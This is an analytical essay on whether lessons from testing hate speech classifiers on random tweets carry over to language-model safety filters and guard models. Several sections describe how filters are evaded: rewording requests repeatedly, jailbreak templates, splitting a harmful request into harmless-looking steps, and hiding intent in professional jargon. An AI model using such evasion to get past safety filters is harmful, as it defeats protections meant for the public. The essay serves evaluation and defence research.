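Hate speech researchers have tested classifiers on large, human-labelled random samples of real posts, which developers of language-model filters have rarely done. The classifiers scored far lower on these samples than on the usual test sets. Enriched test sets probably overstate precision for language-model filters too, and harmless items that resemble harmful ones probably cause most of their false alarms. Recall figures, label definitions, the relative harm of different errors and fixed thresholds are less likely to carry over, because people use chatbots differently from social media and some of the possible harms are far more serious.

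### Testing classifiers on random tweets

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people because of a characteristic such as gender or race, while an offensive one is insulting or vulgar but does not attack or threaten people on that basis.

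The study tested Perspective API, open hate speech classifiers, and two small language models that were simply asked whether each tweet was hateful. Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on earlier academic datasets, and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for known difficulties in hate speech detection. The table gives average precision for the trained classifiers.

| Language | Best open classifier, academic data | Perspective, academic data | Best open classifier, HateDay | Perspective, HateDay |
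|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.8% | 18.7% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| English | 38.2% | 58.9% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| French | 35.7% | 40.1% | 16.0% | 37.7% |
| German | 64.3% | 53.6% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 90.2% | 65.5% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 18.7% | 30.9% | 3.1% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 54.9% | 50.9% | 11.6% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 32.1% | 31.4% | 1.9% | 6.5% |

In four languages (Arabic, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish), the open classifier did better on academic data but Perspective did better on random tweets. So the academic datasets inflated scores and, about half the time, favoured the wrong classifier. The Indonesian classifier's score fell the most, from 90.2% on academic data to 3.5% on random tweets. Its developers may have trained it on some of the same academic data, which would explain the very high first score.

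The two language models did worse than the trained classifiers, but the scoring method put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model about every tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That allows only four scores, so thousands of tweets were tied.

### Why the classifiers failed

Offensive tweets were from 2.5 (French) to 19 (Portuguese) times as common as hateful ones, and the classifiers often confused the two. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking.

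Some neutral tweets also scored high. Many quoted hate speech to discuss it. One, for example, asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others differed by only a few letters from a hateful statement, or were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier message.

The classifiers missed political and gender-based hate disproportionately often. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but few academic datasets cover it. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups targeted in each language's or country's datasets with those targeted in real tweets. Average precision was higher where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant correlation with the number of labelled examples.

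The correlation is suggestive, but it is based on twelve samples that also differed in prevalence. India had a good match and the highest average precision (42.9%), but it also had the highest share of hateful tweets (1.7%), and average precision rises with prevalence.

### What human review would take

Tonneau and colleagues consider these classifiers too unreliable to remove posts automatically, so they calculated how many tweets people would have to review. If moderators read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. If they read 10%, they would find 70–90% in most cases, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day.

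NaijaHate, the earlier study of Nigerian tweets, reached similar conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues trained their best classifiers on tweets chosen by keyword and by an earlier classifier's scores. The classifiers had an average precision of about 83% on held-out tweets from the same collection, but only 34% on 30,000 random tweets. The 34% figure is uncertain because only 49 of the random tweets (0.16%) were hateful, but a classifier from this project got a similar 30.9% on HateDay's Nigerian sample.

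If moderators reviewed the 1% of Nigerian tweets that the best classifier scored highest, they would find 60% of the hateful tweets. If they reviewed the top 10%, they would find 76%. On a typical day in 2023, the top 1% was 9,200 tweets, and moderators would have to read about 10 of them for each hateful one they found. In the next 9%, they would have to read about 350 tweets for each additional hateful one.

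### How much of the fall is due to prevalence?

We can use the review figures to separate the effect of prevalence from that of a change in content. We calculate the false-positive rate from the share of tweets reviewed, the recall and the prevalence, then use it to calculate precision at another prevalence. The last column uses a prevalence of 28%, roughly the hateful share of NaijaHate's enriched collection. The HateDay rows use the midpoints of the ranges above and the average prevalence of 0.7%.

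| Sample | Share reviewed | Recall | False-positive rate | Actual precision | Precision if 28% were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate | 1% | 0.60 | 0.9% | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| NaijaHate | 10% | 0.76 | 9.9% | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| HateDay, typical | 1% | 0.30 | 0.8% | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| HateDay, typical | 10% | 0.80 | 9.5% | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Drawing straight lines between the NaijaHate points gives an average precision slightly above 0.8 at 28% prevalence. This is close to the 0.83 measured on the enriched collection, so the rarity of hate can account for almost all of the drop to 0.34.

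The content may still have differed in difficulty. Most random harmless tweets are probably easier to classify than those in an enriched collection, but random hateful tweets are more varied. About 94% contained none of the keywords the researchers had used to find hate, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets chosen by keyword. The two differences could largely cancel out.

The same calculation is rougher for HateDay because the academic datasets have different class mixes. About 31% of the English academic examples are hateful. If English is typical of the review figures, the error rates on random English tweets would give an average precision of at least 0.7 at that prevalence, but Perspective got 0.59 on the academic data. The academic examples therefore seem harder to classify than random tweets, and the low scores on HateDay come mainly from the rarity of hate. Offensive tweets still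 matter because they are the harmless tweets most likely to be ranked near the top.

Differences in content can also be the main problem, particularly when a classifier's training data comes from another country. NaijaHate tested a classifier trained on HateXplain, a collection of posts in American English. Its average precision was 84% on held-out HateXplain posts but 52% on a difficult Nigerian sample in which half the tweets were hateful, so random scores would have achieved 50%. The classifier gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting that contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur.

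### Early warnings about biased datasets

As early as 2019, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer warned about biased datasets in abuse detection, and Arango and colleagues argued that published results overstated how well hate speech classifiers worked. Neither group had a large random sample for measuring performance on ordinary posts.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, cite a finding by Arango and colleagues that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in a widely used dataset of 16,914 tweets. A classifier could do well on that dataset by learning to recognise how those two people wrote.

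Selecting tweets by known hate words causes a related bias, because the dataset then contains no hate expressed without those words. Rahman and colleagues instead selected tweets with a varied group of classifiers, then trained and tested BERT on those tweets. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| Test tweets | Hateful | Caught | Harmless | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
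|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a known hate word | 119 | 65 | 518 | 88 | 0.48 |
| Without one | 15 | 4 | 294 | 11 | 0.27 |

BERT caught 55% of the hateful tweets that contained hate words and 27% of those that didn't, although the second group had only 15 hateful tweets, too few for a precise estimate. The gap in F1 exaggerates this difference in recall because hateful tweets were also rarer in the second group. If they had been as common as in the first, F1 for the second group would have been 0.37. Most of the false alarms in the table were hard negatives, with 88 of the 99 being non-hateful tweets that contained a hate word.

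### Tests across the two fields

A few researchers have tested toxicity classifiers on chatbot text or guard models on social media posts. For ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues ran existing tools on real prompts to the Vicuna demo and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on different datasets.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
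| OpenAI Moderation, 2023 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| HateBERT | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, trained on six older datasets | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Perspective missed 97% of the toxic prompts. HateBERT caught most of them, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, compared with 7.1% of all prompts. Training on prompts from the same chatbot helped more than training on six older datasets combined. These tools are old now, but the results show that a good score on social media text is weak evidence of good performance on prompts.

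Guard models do worse on social media posts than on machine-written text. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested several on ten combined human-labelled datasets, mostly from social media. Llama Guard had an F1, averaged over both classes, of 0.74, and OpenAI's moderation tool had 0.77. On OLID, a collection of offensive tweets, the same tools scored 0.55 and 0.73. Existing tools averaged 0.92 on machine-written hate speech tests.

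Differences in labelling are at least as plausible an explanation for the guards' results as overfitting to synthetic text, which is what Machlovi and colleagues conclude. Their combined dataset labels a tweet about tear gas at a protest as unsafe because the source dataset recorded whether protests involved force. Under an ordinary safety policy, a guard would be right to pass this tweet. The team's own model, fine-tuned on the combined labels, scored 0.89 on them but only 0.52 on OLID.

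Prompting a large language model now seems to work better than using an older toxicity tool. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) found that Perspective and OpenAI Moderation did poorly on posts from romance-game communities, while DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 0.82 on the Chinese posts and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.78 on the English ones. HateDay's finding that trained classifiers beat general language models may therefore apply only to small models.

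Prompted language models still miss many toxic posts. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a language-model detector missed 24 of 112 posts that people had labelled toxic. Ten of these used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, which some readers might not consider toxic.

### Findings that probably hold

Enriched test sets overstate precision for any classifier if their harmless items are about as difficult as those in real traffic. Mishra and colleagues' results for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are direct evidence of this for guard models.

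*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) compares a safety classifier's decisions with those of human annotators before and after a language model's parameters were edited to make its answers safer. Before the edit, the classifier flagged 84 English responses and the annotators flagged 88. After the edit, the classifier flagged 7 and the annotators flagged 3.

The classifier agreed with the annotators on 96% of responses both times, and the paper calls the evaluation reliable on that basis. But the reduction in harm made the classifier worse at measuring the harm that remained. At most three of its seven later flags can have been right, so its precision was no higher than 0.43, and it reported more than twice as many unsafe responses as the annotators did.

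Hard negatives probably cause most of the false alarms in language-model filters too. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. If 1% of ordinary requests were as difficult as those, they would account for about two thirds of the filter's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of a filter's false alarms on live traffic, so the real share is unknown.

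The remedy may differ for language-model filters, however. Offensive tweets are close to hateful ones in wording, but a better classifier could learn the distinction from the text. A chemist and a would-be poisoner may send exactly the same question, and no classifier that reads only the question can separate them. The developer can avoid some of these false alarms only by accepting more misses.

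### Recall when people change their wording

A filter with 90% recall on a test set may stop fewer than 90% of the people who want harmful answers. Someone who posts an insult usually wants other people to understand it, which limits how far they can disguise it. A chatbot user can disguise a request further because only the model has to interpret it, and can also see immediately whether an attempt worked and try again.

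Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and a user tries ten different wordings. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 65%. With a recall of 99%, it would still be about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that detects the subject may catch every version, but a persistent user learns from each failure, which makes success more likely.

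The ToxicChat results show how much disguise can reduce a classifier's recall. RoBERTa trained on the six older datasets caught 37% of all toxic prompts but only 5% of the jailbreaks. The version trained on ToxicChat caught 84% of jailbreaks, a higher share than it caught of toxic prompts overall. However, Lin and colleagues randomly split prompts from the same two weeks between training and testing, so the same jailbreak template could appear in both sets. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch templates that people invent later.

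Users can also evade a filter without meaning to. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpGuard* that guards miss harmful requests phrased in professional jargon. One of their examples is a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in a valuation, which are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. Hiding them would mislead people, but a general guard may not recognise this.

On 2,275 test examples labelled by experts in finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues' specialised guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. The team built its dataset around a list of technical terms and had GPT-4o write the specialised prompts, so the guard had trained on prompts much like those in the test. Its advantage may therefore be smaller on real requests. Still, as in HateDay's finding about neglected targets, classifiers did worse on kinds of harm that their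 training data barely covered.

No published study seems to follow a deployed filter's recall over time as users adapt to it. Tests with deliberate attackers, such as the one in which Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, are the closest substitute. They show that a weakness exists, but not how many ordinary users have found it.

### What counts as harmful

Definitions of toxicity were written for conversations between people. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't cover a polite request for help making a nerve agent, but it might cover a user swearing at a chatbot about a broken spreadsheet.

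Perspective's definition of toxicity doesn't transfer well even within social media. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It describes one study of political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. The review also notes that agreement between Perspective and a toxicity benchmark may prove little, because the benchmark's labels often come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data.

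For a language-model filter, the harm may be in the response instead of the prompt, and Mishra and colleagues found that labels for the two often disagree. Lin and colleagues' classifier predicted whether the prompt was toxic. The chatbot's response adds little to that task, and including it raised F1 only from 0.721 to 0.726. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a filter needs the response to judge what the model did.

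The harm may also be spread over a whole conversation. Someone could ask for a dangerous procedure in ten harmless-looking steps, and a filter that reads one message at a time could classify each message correctly and still miss the harmful request. HateDay's annotators had a milder version of this problem when replies were missing their context. None of the filter tests discussed here compares a filter with human labels for a random sample of whole conversations, so it is unclear how far recall measured on single messages overstates the filter's protection.

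### Insults and weapons

Judgments about which errors are acceptable don't carry over from abuse detection to language-model filters. In the Nigerian tweet data, raising the share of tweets reviewed from 1% to 10% takes about 350 reviews for each additional hateful tweet found. Few platforms would do that many reviews to find one more insult, and each review also exposes a moderator to unpleasant material. But a developer could reasonably accept 350 extra reviews to catch one serious request for help with a biological weapon.

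An abusive post does more damage when more people see it, so Tonneau and colleagues suggest measuring recall by views of hateful content rather than by number of posts. But the number of views is almost useless for judging the danger of a chatbot's weapons instructions, because only one person may ever read them.

The harm a false alarm does depends partly on timing. A platform can leave a post up while a moderator decides, but a chatbot user is waiting for an answer, so holding every flagged response for human review would often amount to a refusal. There seem to be no published estimates of how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harm for a language-model filter, so figures such as 350 can only illustrate the choice.

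### Thresholds and changing traffic

A threshold that works on one kind of text can miss nearly all the toxic content in another. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught under 3% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Lin and colleagues left prompts unread if Perspective scored them below about 0.04. In their trial, this cut-off missed only one toxic prompt, though about 40% of all prompts scored above it. Perspective therefore ranked the prompts far better than its recall at 0.7 suggests.

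The classifier can change as well as the traffic. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users fixed versions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

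Many guard models take the safety policy as part of their input, so editing the policy can also change their scores. When Machlovi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma several safety rules in one prompt, its scores never reached 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged nothing, even though the model's parameters were the same. A developer who edits the policy therefore has to check the threshold again.

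The mix of traffic also differs between services. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbots, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Some of this gap could come from changes to the tool, which OpenAI offers under a name that always points to the latest version, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The flag rates alone can't show whether the users or the classifier changed, but human labels on a random sample from each service could.

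Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until 31 December 2026 but won't help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement also set a February deadline for new usage requests. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with the old scores. After the shutdown, they won't be able to score new text with Perspective, and any filter that depends on it will need a different classifier and a new threshold.
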